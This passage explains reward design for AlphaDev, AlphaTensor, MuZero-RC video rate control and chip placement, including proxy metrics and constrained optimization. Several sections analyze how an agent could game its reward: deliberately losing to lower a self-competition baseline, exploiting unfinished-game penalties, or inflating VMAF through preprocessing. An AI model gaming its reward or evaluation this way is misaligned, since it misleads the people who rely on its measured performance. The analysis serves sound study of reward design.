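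During training, the team measured running time on ten machines. After training, they timed AlphaDev's programs and the human-written ones again on 100 machines. The new timings avoid the optimizer's curse because they weren't used to choose the programs.

Timing every candidate would have taken far too long, so the search used latency predicted by AlphaDev's network, which has one value output for correctness and another for latency. The system measured the latency of fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. That would be fewer than 240 programs in a search of 12 million, the most AlphaDev explored for any sort.

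AlphaDev trained its network to predict the measured running times, so it could correct some of the network's errors. If the network underestimates the running time for some kind of program, the search produces more programs of that kind, and timing a few of them exposes the mistake. An overestimate is harder to discover, because the search avoids those programs and may never time one. AlphaDev could have missed faster programs this way, but the final timings don't depend on the prediction.

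### Program length as a stand-in for speed

Counting instructions is easier than timing them and gives the same answer every time. Mankowitz and colleagues checked whether program length could replace measured running time by generating correct programs of various lengths and timing each one. A correlation of 1 would mean that each added instruction increases running time by the same amount.

| Routine | Jumps in the program | Correlation of length with latency |
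|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | No | 1.00 |
| Sort 5 | No | 0.98 |
| Sort 7 | No | 0.98 |
| VarSort3 | Yes | 0.65 |
| VarSort4 | Yes | −0.02 |
| VarSort5 | Yes | −0.68 |

In a program without jumps, the processor executes every instruction on each run, so a longer program means more work. Jumps let the processor skip instructions, and a program can be long because it has a separate fast path for each case. Among the VarSort5 programs in the sample, the longer ones tended to be faster, so an agent that minimized length would have tended to favor slower programs.

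The team rewarded short length for the fixed sorts. For the variable sorts, they ran AlphaDev with each reward in turn.

| Routine | Instructions, AlphaDev rewarded for length | Instructions, human version | Latency reduction, AlphaDev rewarded for latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| VarSort3 | 21 | 33 | 3.9% |
| VarSort4 | 37 | 66 | 5.3% |
| VarSort5 | 63 | 115 | 5.8% |

The percentages compare AlphaDev's fastest programs with the human versions, and the fastest programs are not necessarily the short ones in the second column. Even so, no one could have predicted the achievable speed gain of about 5% from the instruction counts, which fell by 36% to 45%.

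AlphaDev-S, another search method, makes random changes to a program and keeps most of those that improve its score. Timing a program after every change was too slow, so AlphaDev-S minimized length, and the team timed its correct programs at the end. When it started from a good human program, AlphaDev-S matched AlphaDev on the fixed sorts, but AlphaDev found faster variable sorts. This result fits the correlations, but the two systems also search differently, so the choice of reward may not explain the whole gap.

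Program length is more clearly a poor measure of speed when some instructions take longer than others. For a problem from a programming competition, AlphaDev found a 29-instruction program that took 12% less time than a 13-instruction program written by a human. AlphaDev's program used additions and subtractions instead of multiplications, which are slow.

Counting operations had already misled people about sorting speed. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2015) found that sorting networks were significantly faster for short lists on real processors, although the numbers of comparisons and swaps predicted no real advantage. The networks were faster because modern processors can work on several instructions at once and conditional copies avoid jumps.

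### What the C++ library gained

AlphaDev's sort 3 has 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. The human version is a sorting network that first puts *B* and *C* in order and later computes the smallest of all three numbers. Since *B* is then no larger than *C*, the smaller of *A* and *B* is the smallest of the three, so AlphaDev's program can omit one copy instruction. AlphaDev also shortened sort 5 from 46 instructions to 42, but its sort 4 has 28, the same number as the human version.

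The team translated the discoveries into C++ for libc++, a widely used standard library. For sort 5, they chose a 43-instruction program over a 42-instruction one because it led to faster C++ code. A compiler translates the C++ back into instructions on each user's system, so the code people run may differ in length from the program AlphaDev found.

The new routines took up to about 70% less time than the library's old ones on lists of five integers. Mankowitz and colleagues report a gain of roughly 1.7% on lists of more than 250,000 numbers. Their detailed timings vary by processor and type of number.

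| Processor | 5 integers (32-bit) | 262,144 integers (32-bit) | 262,144 decimal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake | −70.9% | −1.0% | +1.2% |
| ARMv8 | −61.0% | −1.7% | −1.6% |
| AMD Zen 2 | −69.7% | No significant change | −0.8% |

After the change, the library sorted long lists of decimal numbers slightly more slowly on the Intel processor. The gains for long lists are small because most of the sorting work happens outside the small routines.

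The 70% figure overstates AlphaDev's advantage over human programming. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the gain to the omitted copy and to the use of conditional copies instead of jumps. The human sorting networks in their comparison already had no jumps, and compared with them AlphaDev saved one instruction out of 18 on sort 3 and none on sort 4. Yet the new sort 4 was more than 55% faster than the library's old one on all three processors. So most of the improvement on short lists probably came from removing the old code's jumps, which the human sorting networks could also have done.

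On the Intel processor, the program ran 7% faster on a list of one 32-bit integer, which needs no sorting, and the statistical test rated the difference as highly significant. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute some small slowdowns in the same test, where the program ends in less than a nanosecond, to noise. A significance test can rule out random variation between runs but not a lasting difference in measurement conditions, so gains of about 1% are less certain than their significance suggests.

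### Neri's shorter and faster routines

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that they had proved no sort 3 program has fewer than 17 instructions. Their search of roughly 10³² programs used shortcuts to skip many of them and took more than three days. Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, responded with one program of 14 instructions and another of 15.

The program with 14 instructions contains a loop, so the processor may execute some instructions several times. The one with 15 has no loop or jump and makes the three comparisons, combines the results into a single number, and looks up that number in a small table to find each value's final position. It needs instructions that were probably not part of the original search, such as an addition that includes the result of the last comparison.

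Ullrich and Hack later confirmed the minimum of 17 for programs that only copy, compare and conditionally copy. Their tests omitted ties, but this doesn't weaken the result, because any shorter program that fails these tests would also fail a stricter set. The original claim was therefore right for a limited set of instructions but wrong for all programs, since the exhaustive search covered only the space AlphaDev's designers had chosen.

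Neri's second criticism was about speed. He wrote sort 3 in ordinary C++, without claiming the code was new, and timed it against AlphaDev's program on all 13 orders.

| Processor | Compiler | AlphaDev's time divided by Neri's |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Ryzen 7 1800X | clang 15.0.7 | 1.07 |
| AMD Ryzen 7 1800X | gcc 13.1.1 | 1.25 |
| Intel i7 10510U | clang 15.0.7 | 1.18 |
| Intel i7 10510U | gcc 13.1.1 | 1.29 |

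Compilers turn Neri's version into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, so the longer program was again faster, even without jumps. But Neri tested two processors and gives no margins of error. He also tested the program that AlphaDev wrote in processor instructions, not the C++ version in the library. This may have helped his version, because a compiler can adapt C++ code to the code around it but leaves processor instructions as they are.

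mimicry's *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), a technical report from a company that sells such optimizations, went further by using instructions that process several numbers at once. Its sort 4 has only 12 instructions and took 43% to 69% less time than AlphaDev's on four types of processor. Its sort 3 has nine instructions and was faster than AlphaDev's on three of the four types but 9% slower on the other, AMD's Zen+. Sorting three numbers with nine instructions also took longer than sorting four with 12. The likely reason is that these processors are slow at loading and storing three numbers with instructions designed for four.

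Both Neri's 15-instruction program and mimicry's programs depend on lookup tables. When a benchmark calls one routine repeatedly, the routine's table stays in the processor's fastest memory. In a larger program, other data may push the table out, so these routines may run more slowly than they did in the benchmark.

### Timing every shortest program

AlphaDev returned one good program at a time, but Ullrich and Hack listed every shortest program for sort 3 and timed them all. They found 5,602 programs using the same kinds of instructions as AlphaDev. Each has 11 instructions, or 17 including those that load the numbers from memory and store them back.

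The slowest took 10.9 milliseconds in their standard test and the fastest took 5.8, a nearly twofold difference that length doesn't explain. The slowest had eight conditional copies and six ordinary ones, while the fastest had six conditional and eight ordinary. Modern processors can often perform an ordinary copy between registers by relabeling them, which takes almost no work. The instruction that AlphaDev removed from sort 3 was an ordinary copy, so removing it may have made little difference to the running time.

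These results seem to conflict with the near-perfect correlation that Mankowitz and colleagues found for sort 3. But their sample came from one search method, which may have produced programs that were similar apart from their length. Program length can predict running time well across the programs that one search generates without helping to identify the fastest of the best candidates.

Ullrich and Hack then compared their programs with others, first running each program alone and then using it as part of two standard methods for sorting long lists. The ranks are out of about 5,620 programs, and the table gives the best entry from each outside source in each test.

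| Sort 3 program | Alone | In quicksort | In mergesort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest from the full list | 5.8 ms (1st) | 759 ms (1st) | 1,223 ms (2nd) |
| Ordinary code with swaps | 6.6 ms (928th) | 778 ms (633rd) | 1,318 ms (3,667th) |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 ms (1,494th) | 787 ms (1,129th) | 1,297 ms (2,113th) |
| Neri | 7.1 ms (4,483rd) | 776 ms (546th) | 1,220 ms (1st) |
| mimicry | 8.0 ms (5,569th) | 782 ms (845th) | 1,327 ms (4,202nd) |

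AlphaDev's program was slightly faster than Neri's when each ran alone, whereas Neri had found the opposite on older processors and compilers. In mergesort, Neri's 15-instruction program was the fastest. Measured running time depends on the conditions in which a program runs as well as on the program itself, so a different program would have ranked first in a different test.

The fastest program beat AlphaDev's by 13% when run alone, but by only 4% as part of quicksort. Both figures may be a little high, because Ullrich and Hack picked the fastest of thousands of programs and reported the same timings they had used to pick it. Some of its lead may therefore be luck, a bias known as the optimizer's curse. The standard test uses random values that rarely tie, so a program that mishandled ties would have faced no penalty.

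Ullrich and Hack's search found a sort 3 program in a tenth of a second on an ordinary laptop, while AlphaDev took six minutes on Google's specialized chips. For sort 5, their search took 11 minutes and AlphaDev took about 17 hours. Their search relies on rules of thumb written for sorting, and its fastest settings discard some of the best programs. Ullrich and Hack also proved that sort 4 needs at least 20 instructions of the permitted kinds, not counting loading and storing. Those steps add eight instructions, for a total of 28, the length that AlphaDev and human programmers had already reached.

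### Rewarding AlphaTensor for running time

To make AlphaTensor favor methods that run fast, Fawzi and colleagues changed the reward at each step from *r* to

r′ = r + λb

where *r* is the usual reward of −1 per multiplication, with a penalty for unfinished games. The term *b* is the negative of the measured running time and applies only at the end of a game in which the agent has found a correct method. The designers choose λ, which sets how much a given amount of time counts relative to one multiplication.

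Suppose one method uses 49 multiplications and takes 100 milliseconds, while another uses 50 and takes 95. Their total scores are −49 − 100λ and −50 − 95λ. The second method scores higher if λ is greater than 0.2 per millisecond. With a smaller λ, the slower method scores higher because it uses fewer multiplications.

The new term could also have reopened a loophole. An unfinished game incurs no running-time penalty, so with a large λ the agent might score better by never finding a correct method. Fawzi and colleagues state that they set the penalty for unfinished games so that the agent never gains by using up its moves on purpose. Correctness is still determined by the algebraic check, and running time is used only to rank the methods that pass.

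For each timing, the program multiplied two 8,192×8,192 matrices. It divided each matrix into 16 blocks, combined the blocks with AlphaTensor's method, and used existing software to multiply the blocks. Fawzi and colleagues trained the agent separately for an Nvidia V100 graphics processor and for Google's TPU v2, a chip designed for machine learning.

The resulting methods used the same number of multiplications as Strassen's method applied twice, and more additions, but they ran faster on both chips because the compiler could merge many of the additions into fewer, larger operations. Counting additions would not reveal this effect. The reward had therefore tuned the methods to the compiler as well as to the chip. The methods remained faster on matrices larger than those used in training, but when Fawzi and colleagues ran each method on the other chip, it was slower than the method tuned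 for that chip.

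## Turning a bitrate limit into a reward

AlphaTensor's designers could treat running time as a preference, because a slightly slower method is only slightly worse. But a video service often needs the best picture that fits within a limit on bitrate, the number of bits used per second of video. MuZero-RC, the agent Mandhane and colleagues built to control video compression, had to learn such a limit from its reward.

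### Rate control in VP9

VP9 is a video format, and libvpx is the open-source program that YouTube and other services use to encode videos in it. For each frame, the encoder predicts the picture, partly from other frames, and stores a rounded version of the prediction error. A setting called the quantization parameter (QP), a whole number from 0 to 255, determines how coarse the rounding is. A low QP gives a more accurate picture but uses more bits. Rate control means choosing a QP for every frame.

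The choices affect one another. All the frames share one bit budget, so bits used on a person talking in the first half of a video aren't available for a sports scene in the second half. The encoder also reuses parts of reference frames in later frames, so extra bits used on a reference frame can improve many later ones. Libvpx makes a first pass through the video to collect statistics, such as how much each frame moves, and then encodes the frames in order.

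Mandhane and colleagues measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and encoded pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. Halving it raises the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) by about 3 dB.

The result is a constrained decision problem, in which an agent maximizes one total while keeping another below a limit. Here the state describes the video and the frames encoded so far, and an action is a QP. After the last frame, the agent receives the video's PSNR as its reward and the bitrate as its cost. The goal is to

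maximize expected PSNR, subject to expected bitrate ≤ target

In this standard form, the limit applies to an average. An agent that produced videos at 412 and 612 kilobits per second (kbps) equally often would satisfy a limit of 512 kbps, even though half its videos exceeded it. *Leash* (2025) replaces a limit on the length of every answer from a language model with a limit on the average length, because a limit on every answer is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning.

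### Why one penalty weight can't suit every video

The usual way to solve such a problem is Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces the limit with a price. The agent maximizes

PSNR − λ · (bitrate − target)

where the weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one kbps in decibels. Training alternates between improving the agent at the current price and adjusting the price. If the bitrate is above the target, λ goes up, and if it is below, λ goes down, though never below zero.

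For a fixed λ, the best bitrate is the one at which an extra kbps adds λ decibels. This bitrate differs between videos. Suppose each doubling of the bitrate adds 1.5 dB to video A and 3 dB to video B, and the target is 512 kbps for both.

| Weight λ (dB per kbps) | Bitrate of video A | Bitrate of video B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0042 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 0.0060 | 361 | 721 |
| 0.0085 | 256 | 512 |

With the correct weight for A, B uses twice its budget, and with the correct weight for B, A uses only half of its own. A weight between the two misses both targets. Changing the target to 256 kbps would double both correct weights. Mandhane and colleagues trained on 20,000 videos with five possible targets, so they would have needed up to 100,000 multipliers, none of which would have applied to a new video.

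The same difficulty appears outside video. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked for the largest penalty weight that still left an agent with at least 75% of its unpenalized reward. Across five simulated tasks, that weight ranged from 1 to 30.

For some problems, no fixed weight works. In *Position* (2025), Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien give the example of minimizing cos(*x*) for *x* between 0° and 90° while keeping sin(*x*) at or below some limit. If the limit is 0.5, the answer is 30°. But the weighted sum cos(*x*) + *c* · sin(*x*) is smallest at 90° when *c* is below 1 and at 0° when *c* is above 1, so the solution either breaks the limit or uses none of the allowance. Video is probably easier in this respect, because each extra bit usually improves quality by less than the one before. The paper's other objections apply more directly.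 A weight has no meaning on its own, so designers have to find it by trial and error, and they can relax a requirement by lowering the weight without anyone noticing.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend solving the constrained problem itself, for instance with a multiplier that adapts during training. But adaptive multipliers can be unstable. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the agent's behavior is held fixed, the best multiplier is zero whenever the cost is under budget and the highest allowed value whenever it is over. A small change in cost can therefore flip the multiplier from one extreme to the other. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, damped these swings by also using the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026),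 in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still found oscillations and frequent violations with this approach and report that their own controller cut violations by up to 74%.

### The failed trial with a multiplier

Mandhane and colleagues tried Lagrangian relaxation with MuZero and needed several rounds of tuning to get one stable agent. They compared the agent with libvpx using the BD-rate, the average difference in bitrate between two encoders at equal quality. The agent needed 256% more bits than libvpx, or about 3.6 times as many, for the same PSNR.

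It also handled the limit badly, with only 0.68% of its encodings coming within 5% of the target bitrate. About 25.5% were more than 5% over the target, so roughly 74% were more than 5% under. One would expect misses in both directions if a single bitrate penalty were applied to videos that need different ones.

The trial is weak evidence against multipliers in general, because Mandhane and colleagues report only one agent, took almost all its settings from MuZero-RC, and don't report testing a damped multiplier like the one Stooke and colleagues had proposed.

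### Competing against a moving average

MuZero-RC has no price for bits. For every combination of training video and target, the system stores a moving average of the agent's past PSNR and a moving average of its overshoot, which is the bitrate minus the target. Each new encoding competes with these averages, and its return is

sgn(P − P̄) · [O ≤ 0 and Ō ≤ 0] − sgn(max(O, 0) − max(Ō, 0))

P and O are the PSNR and overshoot of the new encoding, and P̄ and Ō are the stored averages. The function sgn gives +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The square bracket equals 1 if both conditions inside it hold and 0 otherwise.

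If the new encoding and the average are both within the limit, the second term is zero and PSNR decides the result. If either is over the limit, the first term is zero and only the overshoot matters. Here are three possible episodes with a target of 512 kbps:

| What happened | Average bitrate | New bitrate | Average PSNR | New PSNR | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller overshoot | 522 | 516 | 34.0 | 33.8 | +1 |
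| Limit met, better picture | 508 | 510 | 34.0 | 34.2 | +1 |
| New overshoot, much better picture | 508 | 515 | 34.0 | 35.0 | −1 |

Cutting the overshoot from 10 kbps to 4 kbps wins, even though the picture got slightly worse. When both bitrates are within the limit, a gain of 0.2 dB wins. A gain of 1 dB loses if it comes with an overshoot of 3 kbps. A penalty of 0.005 dB per kbps would have subtracted only 0.015 dB for that overshoot, so the better picture would easily have won.

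Mandhane and colleagues point out that this return is equivalent to Lagrangian relaxation with λ = 1 on a modified problem, in which the quality score and the constraint are both signs. Both terms are therefore always −1, 0 or 1, whatever the video's bitrate curve looks like, so a weight of 1 suits every video.

Even when the constraint is compared first, the agent may still risk breaking it. Suppose that aiming just below the target gives an 80% chance of beating the average PSNR and a 20% chance of overshooting, for an expected return of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If aiming much lower removes the risk but beats the average only half the time, the expected return is 0, so the agent does better by accepting some overshoots. An overshoot of 1 kbps lowers the return as much as one of 100 kbps, so the return alone gives the agent little reason to keep a new overshoot small.

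### From Ranked Reward to a baseline for each video

The idea of having an agent compete against its past scores comes from Ranked Reward, a bin-packing method by Laterre and colleagues. The method uses one threshold for all sets of boxes, so a good packing of a difficult set can lose. Laterre and colleagues tried having the agent pack the same set several times, but saw no improvement because their sets were about equally hard.

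Videos differ much more, so MuZero-RC compares each encoding only with earlier encodings of the same video at the same target bitrate. This removes the effect of difficulty but requires the agent to encode every combination of video and target repeatedly. Training produced 400 million frames, which at about 150 frames per video is roughly 27 encodings of each of the 100,000 combinations. Mandhane and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not scale to very large collections, and suggest that a neural network might learn to predict the baseline for videos it hasn't seen.

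The height of the threshold is another design choice. For Ranked Reward, the 75th percentile worked best in training on ten boxes, while the 50th gave the best final results on larger problems. Learning was less stable at the 90th percentile, perhaps because the agent won too rarely to learn what had helped. The benefit of ranking also varied. With 50 boxes, networks playing without search scored 0.84 when trained with the 50th percentile and 0.76 when trained without ranking, but both scored 0.96 on the two-dimensional version of the problem.

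MuZero-RC's threshold is close to its most recent result, because the published pseudocode gives the newest encoding a weight of 0.9 in the moving average and all earlier ones a combined 0.1. The pseudocode counts a tie as a win, while the formula gives it 0. Laterre and colleagues settled ties at random because an agent that gets +1 for matching its old score has no incentive to beat it.

An agent also learns little about how to improve from a single number. *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems* (Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues, 2023) replaced the stored score with a past version of the agent that works on the same problem. The two take turns, and the current agent wins if its finished solution is at least as good. On a route-planning problem and a factory-scheduling problem, this method beat single-player versions of the same algorithm while using half as much search.

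### Could the agent profit from a low baseline?

An agent that competes with its past results could make later wins easier by doing badly now. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analyzed a similar problem in enterprises whose current output helps set their future targets, so they must weigh today's reward against harder targets tomorrow. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025) found that workers in a firm reduced their output when their targets ratcheted up in this way. The response was immediate, and largest when the firm went from little or no ratcheting to some.

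In theory, MuZero-RC could also gain several wins from one deliberate loss. Suppose the agent can't get a certain video above 34 dB within the bitrate limit. Under the formula, repeating 34 dB earns 0 each time. If the agent instead produces a single encoding at 24 dB, it gets −1 and its average falls to 25. Another 34 dB encoding then wins and raises the average to 33.1. The next also wins and raises it to 33.91. Each further 34 dB encoding wins, though it is no better than before, until the average rounds to 34.

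The training method gives the agent no credit for this. Each encoding is a separate episode with its own return, and the search and value network don't account for anything after the video ends. The bad encoding gets −1, so training discourages the choices that led to it. Later wins reinforce only the choices made in those encodings. The agent's inputs also don't include its stored averages, so it can't detect a low baseline.

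Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether such separation is enough. Their agent repeatedly chose between two actions, one of which lowered the immediate reward by half a point and raised the next reward by one point. Agents trained only on the immediate reward mostly ignored the later gain, as intended. But when the researchers trained a population of agents and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, the agents often learned to accept the immediate loss for the later gain. Agents that had done so earlier were receiving the extra point when the researchers compared scores, so the selection favored them.

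Q-learning, a standard method, sometimes failed even without this selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept choosing the investment 80% to 90% of the time, because investing and high rewards occur together for an agent that usually repeats its last action. This failure is less likely in MuZero-RC, which picks videos at random and may encode 100,000 others before it returns to the same one. The risk would be greater if designers trained many agents and kept those with the highest self-competition returns. Mandhane and colleagues instead evaluated their agents on actual quality and bitrate, so an agent gains no advantage by lowering its baseline.

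A low baseline can still arise by accident, which adds noise to the reward. After an unusually poor encoding, an ordinary one beats the baseline, and training reinforces choices that weren't especially good.

### The test on 3,062 clips

Mandhane and colleagues tested MuZero-RC on 3,062 five-second clips from a public set of YouTube videos. They encoded each clip at nine target bitrates between 256 and 768 kbps, for a total of 27,558 encodings. MuZero-RC had used tree search in training, but rate control has to be fast, so in the test it instead chose the QP with the highest probability under its policy network.

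| Rate control | Over the target | More than 5% over | Within 5% of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libvpx | 64.0% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| MuZero with a Lagrange multiplier | 25.8% | 25.5% | 0.7% |
| MuZero-RC | 20.3% | 2.0% | 84.1% |
| Augmented MuZero-RC | 16.1% | 2.3% | 70.1% |

MuZero-RC exceeded the target in 20% of encodings, compared with 64% for libvpx, and also used the budget more fully. The agent had learned to stay under the limit, but nothing in the system enforced it. Most of its overshoots were small, which Mandhane and colleagues consider acceptable in practice. Libvpx's overshoots were mostly small too, which suggests that it aims for the target instead of trying to stay below it, so the difference in overshoot rates partly reflects a different goal.

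A service that needed a strict limit could re-encode any video that came out too large, but this takes time. *Learned Rate Control for Frame-Level Adaptive Neural Video Compression* (2025) similarly criticizes compression methods that repeatedly adjust the bitrate as poorly suited to real-time use.

The agent's gains came from moving bits between frames. In one clip with a scene change near the end, libvpx had almost used up its budget and encoded the last frames badly, while MuZero-RC had saved bits for them. In other clips, MuZero-RC spent more on a reference frame that many later frames depended on, or avoided very poor frames. Avoiding very poor frames helps PSNR in particular because the formula averages squared errors. If half the frames in a video are at 40 dB and half at 30 dB, the video's PSNR is 32.6 dB, but if the halves are at 38 and 32 dB, it is 34.0 dB.

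### PSNR and the held-out metrics

The reward used PSNR alone, but Mandhane and colleagues also measured SSIM and VMAF. SSIM compares the structure of small areas in the original and the encoded picture. VMAF combines several measurements in a formula fitted to viewers' ratings. The table shows how many fewer bits each agent needed than libvpx for the same score, with the standard error over five training runs.

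| Agent | PSNR (optimized) | SSIM (held out) | VMAF (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero-RC | 4.72% ± 0.32 | 3.68% ± 0.33 | 0.53% ± 0.21 |
| Augmented MuZero-RC | 6.28% ± 0.19 | 5.11% ± 0.24 | 1.88% ± 0.12 |

MuZero-RC's gain was about four-fifths as large when measured by SSIM instead of PSNR, but only about a ninth as large when measured by VMAF. All three scores improved, so the agent wasn't raising PSNR by lowering the other two. Still, most of the improvement seems to be in something that affects PSNR but barely affects VMAF. If VMAF is closer to what viewers see, they would notice much less benefit than the PSNR figure suggests. Ratings from actual viewers would be better evidence than any of these formulas.

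Mandhane and colleagues suggest that a future version could use VMAF in the reward. That might produce better pictures, but VMAF would no longer be a held-out metric, and its scores can be raised without improving the picture. *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion* (Zvezdakova et al., 2019) showed that changing the contrast of compressed videos could raise VMAF while SSIM hardly fell. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG* (Siniukov et al., 2021) reported that tuning several kinds of preprocessing raised VMAF by up to 218.8%. When people compared the videos, most of the methods had left visual quality unchanged or made it worse. Even VMAF NEG, a version designed to resist such tuning, rose by up to 23.6%.

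MuZero-RC couldn't use these tricks because it only chooses QPs and can't change a video's contrast. An agent that also controlled preprocessing could use them, and training would push it to do so if its reward were VMAF.

### What the augmented version gives up

The largest reported gain, 6.28%, belongs to a variant that replaces PSNR in the comparison with

PSNR − 0.005 · overshoot

Overshoot is negative when the bitrate is below the target, so unused bits now earn a bonus. With a target of 512 kbps, an encoding with 34.00 dB at 500 kbps scores 34.06, while one with 33.97 dB at 480 kbps scores higher, at 34.13. The agent therefore has a reason to save bits when it can't improve the picture. The constraint still comes first, since the new score applies only when both the encoding and the average are within the limit.

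The variant came within 5% of the target in only 70% of cases, compared with 84% for the original. Leaving some of the bitrate budget unused would reduce picture quality somewhat for a service that has already reserved the bandwidth, but it might suit one that pays for every bit. The BD-rate doesn't show this loss because it compares bitrates at equal quality and doesn't penalize unused budget.

The variant also brings back a fixed weight on bitrate. Mandhane and colleagues chose 0.005 because an extra kbps adds about 0.005 dB on average across their training videos. In a video where it adds only 0.002 dB, the agent can raise its score by 0.06 by saving 20 kbps, even though it loses 0.04 dB. Small changes to the weight made no significant difference in their experiments, and the strict comparison of overshoots keeps a badly chosen weight from encouraging violations.

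### Results on YouTube

DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports that MuZero-RC reduced bitrate by an average of 4% on a portion of YouTube's live traffic. This is stronger evidence of practical use than the test on short clips, since the agent had to handle whatever people uploaded. But DeepMind doesn't give a margin of error or name the quality measure behind the figure, so readers can't tell whether the 4% corresponds to the PSNR result or to a stricter standard. Google DeepMind (2023) repeated the figure and said the work had expanded to decisions about how the encoder groups frames and chooses reference frames, with further savings.

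### Later attempts to train under a limit

Some of the closest parallels since then come from language models, which can use thousands of tokens (short pieces of text) to reason about a problem. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) set a limit on the average length of an answer and used an adaptive multiplier. With the ordinary Lagrangian penalty, answers became extremely short, because the penalty keeps rewarding shorter answers even when they are already within the limit. The same effect may have contributed to the unused bitrate in Mandhane and colleagues' failed trial.

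Liu and colleagues solved this by charging only for the excess. An answer of length *L* with a budget *B* costs

max((*L* − *B*) / *B*, 0)

Unused budget doesn't affect MuZero-RC's return either. Liu and colleagues also cap the multiplier so that a correct answer that is too long never scores below a short wrong one. If the budget is 2,000 tokens and the longest possible answer is 4,000, the cost can't exceed 1. A correct answer earns 1, so the multiplier is capped at 1.

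With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a small reasoning model's average answer length on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, while its accuracy fell only from 51.1% to 50.3%. The average length was still above the budget. The model had learned the limit on training problems where answers were cut off at about 4,000 tokens, and the benchmarks included harder problems and allowed much longer answers.

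*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made the limit impossible to exceed. The model had to solve three problems within 5,120 tokens, and it earned nothing for a problem it didn't reach. Tokens within the budget carried no penalty. A smaller model trained this way used 40% to 63% fewer tokens when it later solved problems one at a time, although its accuracy fell on two of five benchmarks. Yang and colleagues found that explicit length penalties made training collapse, and concluded that constraints are fundamentally better than penalties. The LACONIC results suggest that this conclusion is too strong, since a penalty that adapts and applies only above the budget worked. A hard cutoff is also less practical for video, where it would remove the last frames.

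*Reinforced Rate Control for Neural Video Compression via Inter-Frame Rate-Distortion Awareness* (Cong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent for video encoders that are themselves neural networks. Its reward returns to a weighted sum, which penalizes both the distortion of each frame and the share of the bit budget that remains. The two weights are adjusted during training based on results on separate validation videos, and the bitrate gets a much larger weight on the last frame. The actual bitrate differed from the target by 1.2% on average. This limit too held less well on unfamiliar material, with a difference of 3.9% on a 360-degree video unlike those in training.

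*DQ-Ladder* (2026) applies the limit before encoding. Its agent chooses a resolution and a QP for each version of a video that a streaming service offers, and it may not choose a combination whose predicted bitrate is above the target. The agent can't break this rule to get a better picture, but a video can still exceed the limit if the prediction is too low.

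## Wirelength and other stand-ins for chip quality

MuZero-RC's reward uses the actual size and picture quality of a finished video. An agent that lays out a chip trains on a proxy metric instead, because the qualities that matter can be measured only after several more stages of design.

### Why the final measurements come too late

A chip contains macros, which are large ready-made blocks such as memory arrays, and standard cells, which are small logic circuits. Ariane, an open-source processor used in most of the studies below, has 133 macros and around 100,000 standard cells in its usual test version. A netlist lists the groups of pins that wires must connect, and each group is called a net. In macro placement, a designer or a program chooses a position for every macro. Design software then places the standard cells, builds the network that distributes the clock signal, routes the wires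 and tries to repair any timing problems.

Engineers can measure the length of the routed wires, the power, the area and the timing only after that. Timing depends on slack, the margin by which a signal beats its deadline, so a late signal has negative slack. Worst negative slack is the lateness of the latest signal, and total negative slack is the combined lateness of all late signals.

Uchendu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *See it to Place it*, give three reasons not to train on the results of the full process. It can take weeks for a realistic design. Its later stages also affect the final numbers, so a bad result may not be caused by the macro placement. Finally, many public test circuits lack the manufacturing data that software needs to calculate timing and power.

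Even a partial check of a layout is slow. In *DiversePlace*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed placing the standard cells around finished macro layouts and estimating how crowded the wiring would be. This took just under three minutes per layout for the quickest of eight circuits and almost two hours for the slowest. Their agent produces 10,000 layouts in training, so checking them one at a time would take 20 days for the quickest circuit and more than two years for the slowest. With a simple formula as the score, the agent needed less than two seconds per layout on the quickest circuit, including training time.

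### Half-perimeter wirelength

That formula is half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL). For each net, the program finds the smallest rectangle that contains all the pins and adds its width to its height. It then adds up the results for all nets:

HPWL = Σ [(max *x* − min *x*) + (max *y* − min *y*)]

Suppose a net has pins at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 5). The rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the net contributes 7. If the macro with the third pin moves down so that the pin is at (2, 3), the height falls to 2 and the net contributes 5.

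Wires on a chip run horizontally and vertically, so for a net with two or three pins, the half-perimeter equals the length of the shortest possible wire. For larger nets, the half-perimeter can be too low. Four pins at the corners of a 4×4 square have a half-perimeter of 8, but connecting them takes at least 12 units of wire. The formula also leaves out detours around crowded areas.

A more serious weakness is that HPWL treats all nets alike, while timing depends on the slowest signals. Suppose a macro can sit anywhere on a line from 0 to 10. Three nets each connect it to a pin at 0, and a fourth connects it to a pin at 10. At position *x*, the total wirelength is 3*x* + (10 − *x*), or 10 + 2*x*, which is lowest at *x* = 0. But if the fourth net's signal arrives on time only over a wire of 6 units or less, that layout fails timing, and the macro has to sit at 4 or beyond, where the total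 wirelength is at least 18.

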